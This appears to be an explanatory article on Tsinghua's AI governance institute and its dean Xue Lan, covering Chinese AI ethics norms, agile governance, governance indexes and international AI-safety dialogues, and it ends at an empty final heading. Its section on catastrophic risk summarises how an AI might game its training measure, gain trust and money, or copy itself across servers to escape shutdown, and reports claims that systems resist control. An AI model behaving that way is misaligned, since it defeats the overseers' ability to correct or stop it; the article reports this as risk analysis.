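# Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance and Xue Lan

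## The institute, its dean and the national expert committee

The Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) is a policy research institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, which approved it as a university-level institution in April 2020. Its dean is Xue Lan, a scholar of science and technology policy. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, chairs its academic committee. I-AIIG says it studies how the world should govern AI to raise Tsinghua's academic influence and policy leadership abroad, and "to provide intellectual support for China's active engagement in this arena."

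Xue has two vice deans. Liang Zheng is the more visible in the institute's news, leading delegations and lecturing abroad. The other, according to I-AIIG, is also deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which connects the institute to security studies as well as public policy. The institute says its partners include the Technical University of Munich, Cambridge University, Carnegie Mellon University and two UN bodies, the United Nations Development Programme and the International Telecommunication Union.

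The institute's main public event is the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum. Its Chinese site lists an edition for every year from 2020 to 2025. The 2025 forum opened on 27 November at the University of Melbourne. The institute also runs lecture series and a youth bootcamp on using AI for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, and it publishes newsletters.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, assessed I-AIIG in *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*. When it was published, Britain and the United States had government bodies for reducing AI risks, but China had no official equivalent. The paper identified five Chinese organisations with government links as the most promising for such bodies to talk to. It listed I-AIIG only for international cooperation, because I-AIIG does policy research and brings people together, while others on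 the list test models or write technical standards. As evidence, IAPS cited the forum, which had included an event on the safety of advanced AI, and I-AIIG's part in track 2 dialogues, which are talks between unofficial experts from different countries, held alongside or in place of government talks.

IAPS also noted that the institute's leaders had spoken repeatedly about extreme risks from AI. Those discussions mostly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The risk discussed most often is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Xue raised it in a talk that Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, carried in English. He asked whether artificial general intelligence could one day become uncontrollable and threaten the survival of human society, and said ChatGPT had made many experts take the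 question seriously.

The newest part of the institute is a hub of the United Nations University (UNU), the UN's network of research institutes. A hub is a formal collaboration between UNU and a host university, not a new UN agency. United Nations University (2026) announced the Tsinghua hub on 7 April 2026, after UNU's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, and Tsinghua's Bin Yang signed the agreement. It is among the first in mainland China. Liang Zheng runs it with Jaimee Stuart of UNU's institute in Macau. At the launch, the hub's work was still only planned. The plans cover joint studies of AI risk monitoring and ethical evaluation, a dual master's degree, UNU internships, and training for policymakers, with an emphasis on the Global South.

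Little is public about who funds the institute. I-AIIG names no funder and gives no budget in its overview. An earlier version of its Chinese site had menu headings for government projects, company projects and self-directed research, and another for a "strategic cooperation and development committee", so I-AIIG has presented itself as working with both the state and industry. Those headings are missing from a later version of the menu. They did not identify sponsors or amounts, so outsiders cannot tell from them how much of the institute's income comes from ministries or from the AI companies whose regulation it studies.

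### Xue Lan's career and posts

Xue was born in Beijing in 1959. He earned a doctorate in engineering and public policy from Carnegie Mellon University in 1991, was an assistant professor at George Washington University, and returned to China in 1996 to join Tsinghua. From 2000 to 2018 he helped lead its School of Public Policy and Management, serving as dean for the last ten years. According to *薛瀾*, his entry in the Chinese online encyclopedia Baidu Baike, he became dean of Schwarzman College, Tsinghua's residential college for an international master's programme, in September 2018. He still holds that post and is also dean of I-AIIG. His fields are science and innovation policy, crisis management and global governance, and he came to AI from studying how governments handle new technology rather than from computer science.

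Biographies of Xue usually list his advisory posts without dates, and some still include posts whose stated term has ended. The status of the four posts most relevant to AI governance is as follows.

- Chair of the national expert committee on AI governance, whose first major document appeared in June 2019. He still has the title: Fudan University's *Xue Lan* (2026), a biography dated 16 July 2026, includes it.
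- Member of the UN Committee of Experts on Public Administration, 24 people who advise the UN's Economic and Social Council. The council first appointed him on 22 July 2021 and, as Tsinghua reported in *Xue Lan has been reappointed as a member of the UN Committee*, gave him a second term from 1 August 2025 to 31 July 2029. This one is current. Members serve in a personal capacity, so he does not represent China there.
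- Member of the Leadership Panel of the Internet Governance Forum, a UN-convened meeting on internet policy. The Secretary-General appointed him in August 2022 for two years, as Global Issues reported in *UN chief appoints inaugural Internet Governance Forum Leadership Panel* (2022). He outlasted that term, since he sat with the panel at the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2025* (2025) session. The panel then asked, in its *Leadership Panel 2025 Report to the United Nations Secretary General* (2025), to continue beyond its current mandate. The forum's website still shows the old membership. Whether he has a seat in late 2026 is unclear.
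- Counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet. Schwarzman College's *Lan Xue* and the World Economic Forum's *Xue Lan* both include the post, and neither gives a date for it. The Fudan biography leaves it out. But that biography also leaves out the UN committee, where his seat is certain, so the omission proves little. The counsellorship is best treated as a post he has held and may still hold.

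He also sits on an advisory board on science, technology and innovation at the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and has long been affiliated with Carnegie Mellon and the Brookings Institution in Washington. Such posts give a scholar access to officials, but they do not show that officials took his advice. The expert committee is a better place to look for that evidence, because one can compare its documents with later rules.

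### The national expert committee

The committee's full name, the National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee, refers to the New Generation AI Development Plan, the national AI strategy that the State Council published in 2017. The office responsible for carrying out that plan, led by the Ministry of Science and Technology, set up the committee. According to the announcement of the committee's *新一代人工智能治理原则* (*Governance Principles for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*), the office wanted more research on the legal, ethical and social problems of AI and a stronger Chinese role in its international governance. The committee advises the ministry and has no power to license, inspect or fine anyone.

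It published the principles on 17 June 2019, after inviting suggestions online and consulting experts and other parties. The eight principles are harmony and friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusiveness and sharing, respect for privacy, security and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration, and agile governance. Much of the text is general. Under the first principle, for example, AI should serve the common well-being of humanity and conform to human values, and developers should avoid misuse and abuse. In *New principles in place for future AI growth*, an article in the state newspaper China Daily, Zhang (2019) described the document as a framework for scientists and lawmakers.

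The eighth principle, agile governance, is the least generic. It combines respect for the way the technology develops with prompt attention to risks as they appear. Written three years before ChatGPT was released, it also calls for continuing research into the dangers of more advanced AI in the future.

On 25 September 2021 the committee issued the *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, and the science ministry posted them on its website the next day. The Chinese text presents them as a way to put the 2019 principles into practice. They contain six basic requirements: advance human well-being, promote fairness and justice, protect privacy and security, ensure that AI is controllable and trustworthy, strengthen responsibility, and improve people's understanding of ethics. Another 18 apply to specific activities in managing, developing, supplying and using AI.

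The requirement on control is the most concrete of the six. People must keep full power to make their own decisions. They may choose whether to accept an AI service, and may end an interaction or stop a system's operation at any time, so that AI remains under human control. Verdict, a technology news site, highlighted the point about decision-making power when the Norms appeared. Most of these provisions protect users of ordinary products. A right to stop a system is useful only if the system can actually be stopped, and the Norms set no test by which a developer could show this. That gap matters more for frontier AI than for the recommendation feeds and voice assistants of 2021.

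The Norms have no legal force of their own. In China, the national legislature passes laws, the State Council issues administrative regulations, and ministries issue departmental rules, but an expert committee can do none of these. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), introducing its translation, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), noted that the document specifies no means of enforcement or punishment for violations. AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists them as proposed and not yet enacted. The label is right that they lack legal force, but it could mislead because the committee published a finished text, not a draft awaiting a vote.

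The Norms are also broader than AGORA's description of them as applying mainly to the private sector. Their definition of "management" includes strategic planning, resource allocation, supervision, and making policies, regulations and technical standards. In China, officials do most of this work. The text therefore addresses regulators as well as companies, although the committee could compel neither.

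Unlike the committee's Norms, which are aspirational, China's 2026 rules on AI ethics set binding requirements. The draft, translated by CSET as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, requires companies, universities and other organisations that create AI systems to set up an ethics review committee or hire one from outside. The reviewers must confirm that the technology does not endanger human life or undermine the social order led by the Communist Party. China issued the final trial version in April 2026. CADE's *China introduces trial ethics rules for AI research and development* reported that the Measures came from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other government departments. The Norms may have influenced the Measures, but an overlap in subject is not evidence that they did.

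It is also unclear whether the committee is still active. In March 2023 China's leadership reorganised the science ministry, placing a new Communist Party commission above it and moving some of its functions to other departments. Fudan's biography and *Xue Lan on AI Governance*, a 2026 piece in the newsletter Pekingnology, both call Xue the committee's chair, but the title doesn't show that the committee meets or that a ministry listens to it. The committee's two well-known documents both predate the reorganisation, and it is not known to have published norms of similar weight since 2021. It may still give advice in private, as Chinese expert bodies often do.

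### Agile and adaptive governance

The eighth of the 2019 principles, agile governance, has lasted best, and Xue has become its main advocate abroad. He summarized it on 30 April 2026 at a panel on Capitol Hill in Washington, in remarks the institute published as *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). He distinguishes agile governance, which concerns how a regulator behaves when it makes and applies a rule, from adaptive governance, which concerns how a whole body of rules builds up over the years.

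Agility starts from the premise that regulation is always slower than technology. Regulators should therefore act quickly, accept that their rules won't be accurate or comprehensive, and fix the gaps later. Government and companies should also stop what Xue calls the game of cat and mouse and work on risks together, partly because a company's engineers usually learn of a new problem before officials do and have little reason to report it to someone who will use it against them. Xue's last element is therefore restraint in punishment. Regulators should avoid heavy penalties where a nudge may be enough, except when there is a clear danger to the public.

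On the adaptive side, Xue said, China began with principles, went on to foundational laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and then added regulations as new kinds of AI appeared, rather than trying to write one overarching AI law at once. Companies' voluntary safety commitments form a further layer, and leading Chinese firms updated theirs at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in 2025. The actual order was less tidy than Xue's account, and legislators were not working from the committee's principles. The Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017, two years before the principles, and the laws on data security and personal information followed in 2021.

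His example of a rule made in response to a new technology is China's measures on generative AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months Chinese companies were preparing their own chatbots. China already had rules for recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, but these only partly fitted a system that would write about anything a user asked. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published a draft in April 2023, only about five months after ChatGPT's release. The regulator and six other departments issued the final *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* in July, which took effect on 15 August 2023.

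The text changed a good deal in those three months, mostly in the companies' favour. The draft required providers to guarantee that their training data were true and accurate, which no company that trains on text from the open internet could do. The final version requires them to take effective measures to improve the data's quality. The draft also allowed fines of up to 100,000 yuan where no existing law set a penalty. The final version dropped these fines but kept warnings, orders to correct a problem and, for stubborn or serious cases, suspension of the service. Regulators also exempted organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. These changes fit Xue's description of agility quite well, including the preference for warnings over fines.

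Xue said that China updates such regulations "from time to time", but since August 2023 much of the updating has come through new documents that supplement the Interim Measures. Regulators added rules on labelling AI-generated content in 2025. More important for safety, the national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) wrote a technical standard for testing what generative AI systems produce, with checks for bias, privacy violations and political control over content. IAPS found that the committee was turning this into a national standard with more authority. The tests spell out a general duty in the Measures, and they can change without an amendment to the Measures.

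One objection to governing this way is that companies cannot plan well when the rules are openly provisional. A company may spend many months and a great deal of money on a model without knowing what rule will apply on release day. China often labels its rules "interim" or "trial", which acknowledges the uncertainty but does not reduce it. Another objection is that officials get wide discretion, since they decide how to handle cases the rules knowingly leave open, and who gets a nudge and who gets a penalty. Companies that must stay on good terms with the regulator are unlikely to challenge its decisions, and a large company with staff in Beijing will find out what an official really wants sooner than a small one will.

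Xue's reply follows from his starting point. Waiting for a complete rule leaves companies uncertain, because they have no rule for a period and often get a harsh one after something has gone wrong. Early rules at least show companies where regulation is heading, and if penalties are light, a company that misreads one loses little. The 2023 draft supports him, since the regulator published an unworkable requirement, heard about the problem, and changed the requirement before it did any damage.

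The reply is much better on uncertainty than on discretion. Heavy penalties remain available for what Xue called a "clear danger to public interests", but he did not say who judges what is clear or how a company might contest the judgment. That exception can extend far beyond safety, because the system's testing standard covers political content as well as privacy and bias. He acknowledged that the Chinese system "still has weaknesses and problems" but did not say which.

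Revision does not always add protection, either. An early draft of TC260's testing standard mentioned long-term risks, including deception by AI systems and help with making biological weapons. IAPS noted that when the committee began turning the standard into a national one, the first draft of the national version did not mention these risks.

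## Measuring AI governance: the 2025 report and the 2026 index

Counting a country's AI rules doesn't show how well it governs AI, because some rules have no force and others leave out serious risks. I-AIIG's *Stride Toward the Measurable AI Governance* (2025), a short review of the year, argued for a common measure, and the institute presented a draft index in 2026.

### The case for a common yardstick

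I-AIIG issued the review in Melbourne in November 2025. Xue probably presented it at the institute's forum there, since the *Agenda of the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2025* (2026) lists him for a "Report Release".

The main finding is that governments, international bodies and companies are doing a lot to govern AI but achieving little, which the institute calls "superficial prosperity but insufficient effectiveness". The two AI bodies that the UN set up in August 2025 can only advise. The G20 has mostly produced statements of principle, and groups led by developing countries lack money for the skills and infrastructure they want to build. In the institute's view, the Paris summit of February 2025 weakened the safety agenda of earlier AI summits. The institute judges scientists and companies more favorably, citing a joint statement by Chinese and Western scientists and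 the safety commitments that Chinese firms signed at a session of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. But it adds that these voluntary efforts have not become enforceable limits.

I-AIIG traces the weakness to four "structural contradictions". Governance needs stable knowledge, but AI's abilities and risks keep changing, so rules arrive late. Policymakers treat development and governance as opposites, and put governance off for fear of slowing growth. States that see AI as a strategic asset loosen their rules at home and seek friendly alliances abroad, which leaves little room for rules that bind everyone. Finally, regulators' tools are too crude, and regulators lack a common measure for turning broad agreement into verifiable standards.

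The point about national competition is less even-handed than it looks. The institute describes the United States and the EU as leaning towards "regulatory deregulation", and later uses the same phrase for countries that follow a "competitive logic". It describes China as combining development with governance, and presents China's industrial programme, "AI+", as part of that combination rather than as a move in the competition.

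The report recommends that regulators use sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new products in real conditions, and build safety into technical standards early, an approach close to Xue's agile governance. It also recommends that rival countries talk regularly where their interests overlap, above all on AI safety, and that companies turn their voluntary safety frameworks into commitments that auditors can verify. Finally, it calls for a systematic, numerical framework for evaluating AI governance. I-AIIG issued a companion report the same month, *Advancing Inclusive Global AI Development through Jointly Built and Shared AI Infrastructure* (2025).

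The institute expects a common yardstick to do four things:

- Give governments shared facts to argue from, so that they misjudge one another less.
- Show each country where it is weak, for example if it has "strong technology, weak regulation".
- Draw money towards governance and international cooperation, which investors neglect because the costs are high and the returns slow.
- Help different regulatory systems work together, so that countries can move towards recognising one another's standards.

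An index could plausibly serve as a diagnostic, and a poor ranking sometimes embarrasses a government into spending. Getting regulatory systems to work together is much harder. Two countries could both score 70 while testing their models for quite different things, so neither would have a reason to accept the other's certificates. Engineers would have to compare the actual tests.

I-AIIG concludes that governance is falling further behind development, yet says that the world has no common tool for measuring governance. The conclusion may well be right, but it therefore rests on the institute's judgment of events.

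### The World AI Capacity Index

The 2025 review mentions "the Index" in passing. On 18 July 2026, Xue presented an index, the *World AI Capacity Index Report*, as a consultation draft at a forum that I-AIIG ran during the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026), the institute's account of the day, defines AI capacity as a country's ability to turn computing resources, data, talent and institutions into lasting economic and social value.

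The index has six dimensions. Knowledge creation, technology diffusion and value generation mainly concern development, while strategic governance, regulatory capacity and adaptive learning mainly concern governance. The institute complains that policymakers treat development and governance as opposites, and it responds by putting all six dimensions into one model.

In a single total, however, strong technology can make up for weak regulation, which would hide the imbalance that the 2025 review called for a measure to reveal. Publishing six separate scores for each country would avoid this. The definition also treats safety oddly, because it makes regulation part of a country's ability to profit from AI. A regulator that blocked a lucrative but dangerous model might raise its country's score for regulatory capacity and lower its score for value generation.

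Using data from 92 countries, I-AIIG found large differences in AI capacity. It also found that development outpaces governance in many countries, and that regulatory institutions and participation in international standards are unevenly spread. These findings closely match what the institute concluded in 2025. Whether the data confirm the earlier view depends partly on the scale. Many indexes score countries against the best and worst performers. Such a scale can show that a country trails its peers by more on regulation than on research, but not whether it has too little regulation for the AI it uses. To determine that, the institute would have to define how much governance a given level of AI requires.

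Outsiders cannot check how it handled this. The institute's account of the launch contains no indicators, weights or ranking, and none appear to be public elsewhere. On 10 October 2026 the institute's home page still featured the November 2025 reports but not the index. People at the forum may have received copies, but the consultation is narrow if the wider public cannot see the draft.

The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China disclosed more when it released its annual index of AI innovation at the same conference on 17 July. The index covers 46 countries and has 41 indicators, grouped under 15 headings and five broad dimensions, according to *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (刘, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily. The United States scored 78.44 and China 60.49, and the gap between them shrank from 22.02 points in 2023 to 17.95 in 2025.

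Weights matter even when every underlying figure is correct. In an invented example, Country A scores 80 on each of the three development dimensions and 40 on each of the three governance dimensions, while Country B scores 55 on each development dimension and 60 on each governance dimension.

| Method (invented scores) | Country A | Country B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | 60 | 57.5 | A |
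| Average, governance counts for two thirds | 53.3 | 58.3 | B |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 56.6 | 57.4 | B |

A loses its lead if governance counts for more than about 56 per cent of the total, which is not far from an equal split. The geometric mean multiplies the scores instead of adding them, so a weak area lowers a country's overall score more, and B wins even with the same weights. The rankings differ in how far they allow excellent research to compensate for poor regulation. None of them is a mistake, and more data would not settle which to use.

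### Could the index be neutral?

I-AIIG's stated mission includes supporting China's part in international AI governance, so it has a stake in how China scores. It earlier wrote a consultation draft, *全球人工智能治理与中国方案* (*Global AI Governance and the Chinese Solution*), with the technology company Alibaba. In July 2026, Xiao Qian, a vice dean of I-AIIG, set out China's position for the state broadcaster CGTN in *China's vision for global AI governance* (Xiao, 2026). A month later, the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, published *Leading Global AI Governance by Expanding the Supply of International Public Goods* (Xue and Chen, 2026). Chen works at a research centre for Xi Jinping Thought.

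Interested parties were also involved in the launch. The institute's programme, *2026 WAIC From Consensus to Action* (2026), lists Huawei, which sells AI chips, as co-organiser and the WAIC organising office as "guiding organization". Several UN agencies supported the event, but that doesn't mean they examined the index. There is no evidence that Huawei or the organising office influenced the scores.

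A rival index from Fudan University in Shanghai illustrates the risk. Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance released its *Global AI Governance Index (2026)* the day before Xue presented his, and Xue sits on that centre's international advisory board. China Daily reported the result under the headline *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026). According to the newspaper, the Fudan team said its data showed China's "distinct approach" of balanced growth, responsible management of risk and sharing AI's benefits, but a ranking alone cannot establish all of that. The full Chinese text, *全球人工智能治理指数（2026）*, opens with a quotation from Xi Jinping, though Fudan has at least published a full report that critics can examine.

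Being produced in one country doesn't disqualify an index. *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira, 2025) describes nine AI indexes, and some of the best known come from universities and firms in the United States and Britain, which have their own interests in AI. Chinese institutes can also publish results that put China well behind, as the innovation index did.

An index can also be biased towards what is easy to count. Levy Yeyati argued in *Are we ready for AI?* (2025) that existing readiness indexes often misrepresent countries' abilities by rewarding formal strategies and patents. A governance index has the same weakness if a country gains points for every document it issues. China's unenforceable 2021 Norms would then count in its favour, and so would the non-binding statements that I-AIIG itself says create "an illusion of action". Counting inspections, penalties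 and corrected products would be better, but governments publish much less about these.

The institute's choice of dimensions also needs outside scrutiny. "Adaptive learning" sounds close to Xue's own idea of adaptive governance. Indicators that reward frequent revision would give China's approach an advantage over a single comprehensive law such as the EU's AI Act, while either approach could do well if the indicators reward evidence that regulators correct their errors. Outsiders can't tell which kind of learning earns points without seeing the indicators.

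Other organisations already follow some of the practices that would help. In a technical paper on its AI index, the OECD describes how it fills gaps in the data, puts indicators on a common scale, weights them and combines them, and OECD committees discussed versions of the paper. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) list the advisory council for the readiness index of Oxford Insights, a British consultancy. Its members include an adviser to Bangladesh's AI programme and the director of AI innovation at AI Singapore. I-AIIG could go further by having people from several countries agree on the indicators and weights before anyone calculates a score. It could then publish the data and show how the ranking changes under other reasonable weights. A team with no tie to the institute should be able to reproduce every country's score, including China's.

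### Xue's argument about technology and society

Xue gave the fullest explanation for measuring institutions alongside computing power in a 2026 speech at Tsinghua, which Pekingnology published in English. He argued against technological determinism, the belief that better models will bring social and economic benefits more or less automatically. Xue thinks AI has entered its "second half", in which the main task is to build a sociotechnical system around it, meaning the infrastructure, rules, organisations and habits that people need to use a technology well.

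His main example is the car. For a decade or two after Karl Benz built his prototype, cars were toys for the rich. Between about 1910 and 1945, Ford cut the price of the Model T from $850 to $300, governments built roads, and filling stations, car loans, insurance, driving licences and traffic lights followed. Each of these made cars more useful and increased demand for the rest. After the Second World War, mass car ownership changed society, leading to suburbs, shopping malls and a world politics of oil. Xue compares today's large language models to the engines of the early cars.

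Xue says AI needs three kinds of infrastructure. The physical kind includes chips, data centres, networks and electricity. The institutional kind includes auditing, certification, and rules on who owns data and who is liable when a system fails. The third kind is organisational and cultural. Companies have to redesign their work around AI instead of adding it to existing routines, and people need skills and a reason to trust the systems. Some things belong to more than one kind, such as technical standards for calling on AI models, which work rather like traffic signals.

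Xue concludes that institutions, organisations and culture matter as much as technical capability, and that lacking any one of these would make lasting competitiveness difficult. He did not extend this reasoning to the index, but if a country cannot make up for a missing element, the geometric mean fits his theory better than a simple average.

His evidence is suggestive but thin. He cites unnamed consulting firms on disappointing returns from AI, and says that successful large-scale adoption is still the exception. In medicine, AI systems could reportedly read scans more accurately than doctors several years ago, but it was still unclear who would take responsibility for a mistake. California officials told him that driverless trucks were technically ready for long-haul freight but would spread slowly because drivers' unions opposed them. Even the example of the car supports him less than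 he suggests, because the Model T's price fell as a result of better manufacturing as well as a larger market.

Two studies from 2026 bear on the claim, though neither isolates the effect of institutions. One is Stanford University's AI Index. According to a summary by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, the best models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, rose from roughly 60 per cent to nearly 100 per cent, and Stanford warned policymakers not to judge a country's ability to deploy AI by a single benchmark. Stanford also put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at about 2.7 per cent. Because that gap is so small, large differences in how the two countries use AI probably have causes other than model performance.

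Those causes need not be institutions in Xue's sense. The other study, the Chinese innovation index that 刘 reported on, found that leading Chinese models cost about a quarter as much to use as similar American ones, and that China accounted for 88.7 per cent of humanoid robots shipped worldwide in 2025. Low prices and a large manufacturing base are more likely to explain such figures than liability law or public trust. The index also reported that demand for running large models was growing exponentially. This seems inconsistent with Xue's account of slow adoption, although companies can use AI heavily and still earn poor returns from it.

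Trucking is a better test because companies can take the same technology to places with different rules. Aurora, an American developer of self-driving trucks, began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in 2025, while California still barred heavy driverless trucks. Xue is right that rules can keep out a technology that works. But Texas had allowed driverless vehicles since 2017, and Aurora still had to wait until its technology was good enough.

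## Xue Lan and the diplomacy of catastrophic AI risk

Xue's comparison with the car involves a technology that its driver controls, but since 2023 he has also joined foreign scientists in warning that AI may escape human control. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) describes how this could happen with advanced systems and what governments should do about it. Xue was one of its 25 authors, and the journal Science published the final version in May 2024.

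Their account of how control could fail starts with training. Developers reward a system for behaviour they can measure, which never quite matches what they want, so the system may learn to satisfy the measure instead. A capable system with the wrong goal could then win people's trust, acquire money or copy itself across servers so that nobody could shut it off. People could also lose control without any scheming by the AI, because companies and armies that keep people checking every decision may lose to rivals that don't, and so hand more and more decisions to AI.

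Bengio and colleagues estimated that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI papers concerned safety, and they asked large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on it. They wanted governments to require developers to register frontier systems and give outside auditors deep access from the start of development. Developers would also have to produce a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system's risks are acceptable, which would put the burden of proof on them. The group said governments should be ready to license or halt the development of exceptionally capable systems. Until such rules existed, it wanted companies to make "if-then" commitments, stating which safety measures they would take if a model showed a particular dangerous ability.

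Some of this suits Xue's agile governance, especially a proposal for requirements that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain milestones and relax if progress slows. Licensing is less consistent with his preference for nudges, though his exception for clear public danger could cover it. His signature, one of 25, doesn't show how much weight he puts on each demand.

### The scientists' statements

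The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists issue joint statements on extreme AI risks. Andrew Yao, who chairs I-AIIG's academic committee, founded them with Bengio and two others. Xue did not sign the first statement but signed the next three, according to the signatory lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

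| Meeting | Did Xue sign? | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | No | Coordinated global safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Yes | Red lines for AI, registration of large models, a third of research budgets for safety |
| Venice, September 2024 | Yes | Emergency agreements, safety cases before release, research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Yes | Mandatory safety evaluations, verifiable red lines, systems that are safe by design |
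| London, 2026 | Unclear | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Yao and another Tsinghua professor, but not Xue.

The Beijing text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is the most specific about what AI must never do. Under it, no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, unduly increase its own power, or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. It also should not carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its designers and regulators about its ability to cross the other lines. A country would keep its access to global markets only if an international audit found that its rules met a common standard.

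"Unduly" and "substantially" need definitions before anyone can test for them. In Venice, the signatories proposed early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model may be close to a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing, while developers of models above them would have to make a safety case. By the Shanghai meeting, the signatories wrote that some existing systems could already undermine their creators' efforts to control them and tended to do so.

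After the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, the scientists took their statements to senior Chinese officials. IDAIS, which organised the meetings, reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines in private, but this did not commit them to anything.

### Safety as a global public good

Xue had a larger part in a working report, published by several Chinese institutions in July 2024, that described AI safety as a global public good. Singer, Elmgren and Guest identify him as the report's lead drafter in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. In September 2024 the scientists in Venice based IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) on the same idea.

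The term comes from economics, where a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and from which it is hard to exclude anyone. If a laboratory in Beijing publishes a better way to detect deception by an AI system, a laboratory in San Francisco can use it too, and both countries are safer. But the country that pays for the work gets only part of the benefit. Suppose a safety project costs 10 and is worth 4 to each of five countries. It would be worth 20 to them together, but no country would spend 10 alone to get 4, and each would rather wait for another to pay.

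Competition makes the shortage worse. A company that delays a model for extra tests pays for the tests and also falls behind rivals that skip them. The small share of AI papers on safety fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since a young field may be small for other reasons.

Protection also depends heavily on whoever is least careful. A country with excellent testing is still exposed to a pathogen designed with another country's model, so it is in its own interest to help even a rival make safer models. For this reason, the Venice signatories asked states to keep safety work separate from their competition over AI capabilities.

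The separation is hard to make. A detailed test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and techniques that make a model follow instructions reliably also make it more useful as a product or a weapon. Singer and colleagues found American policymakers worried that technical cooperation would improve such dual-use abilities in China. The public-good argument is therefore stronger for incident reports, emergency contacts and general testing methods than for all safety research. The Venice signatories also wanted research on ways for states to check one another's safety claims without exposing secrets, because rivals have little reason to trust promises they cannot verify.

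### A Chinese counterpart to the safety institutes

Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes in November 2023. A year later nine countries and the European Union formed an international network of such institutes without China, although individual Chinese experts attended some meetings. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from a Stanford University project, leaves open whether the organisers excluded China or China had been too slow to set up an institute that could join.

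Several groups in Beijing and Shanghai were by then bidding for the role. China settled on a network of existing organisations, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), so the government did not have to choose between them. Xue chaired the launch on 11 February 2025, at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit that I-AIIG organised with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. According to Tsinghua University's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), he introduced CnAISDA as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute and said it would represent the Chinese side in talks with other such institutes.

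Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, divides the eight founding members into three groups:

- Universities and research institutes: Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.
- State-backed laboratories: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute.
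- Government-affiliated think tanks: the China Center for Information Industry Development and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT).

The presence of the Center for Information Industry Development surprised Singer and colleagues because the center had little connection with AI. It mostly serves industry, and they suggest that it may provide administrative support or argue for development against the safety specialists.

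Tsinghua is at the centre of CnAISDA. The network's listed address and telephone number are both at the university, and Yao leads two Tsinghua bodies as well as the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who heads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, publicly championed the network, though its website didn't name her. Xue's exact rank is harder to establish because CnAISDA announced no director at its launch. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, lists him among CnAISDA's leaders, along with Yao and the Beijing scientist Zeng Yi, but gets the network's founding date wrong by four months.

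For the Carnegie study, Singer and colleagues conducted dozens of interviews and surveyed hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Communist Party documents. They concluded that CnAISDA's main function was to represent China abroad. It appeared to have no staff, research team or budget of its own, while the British institute had more than 100 full-time staff and £50 million a year. The British institute and its American counterpart also tested companies' models for risks such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CnAISDA's website was only in English, and its English name put safety before development, while its Chinese name put development first.

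Three of CnAISDA's members, CAICT and the laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai, tested models themselves, though Singer and colleagues found the quality of the tests sometimes unclear. China therefore had people who could do the work. Neither the British nor the American institute began with legal power to force a company to hand over a model, so the main things CnAISDA lacked were dedicated money, staff and an agreed means of access to the companies.

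The Carnegie researchers thought that the experts behind CnAISDA were sincerely worried about catastrophic risk, while the party backed them largely because it wanted a place in global discussions. They also saw signs that the group might be influencing China's leaders. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top 24 officials, held a study session on AI, and the official summary called for systems to monitor risks, give warnings and respond to emergencies. This is weak evidence that Xue or his colleagues influenced the leadership. The expert who briefed the Politburo was Zheng Nanning, whose university, Xi'an Jiaotong, is not a member of CnAISDA, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that year's WAIC noted.

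### What CnAISDA has done since

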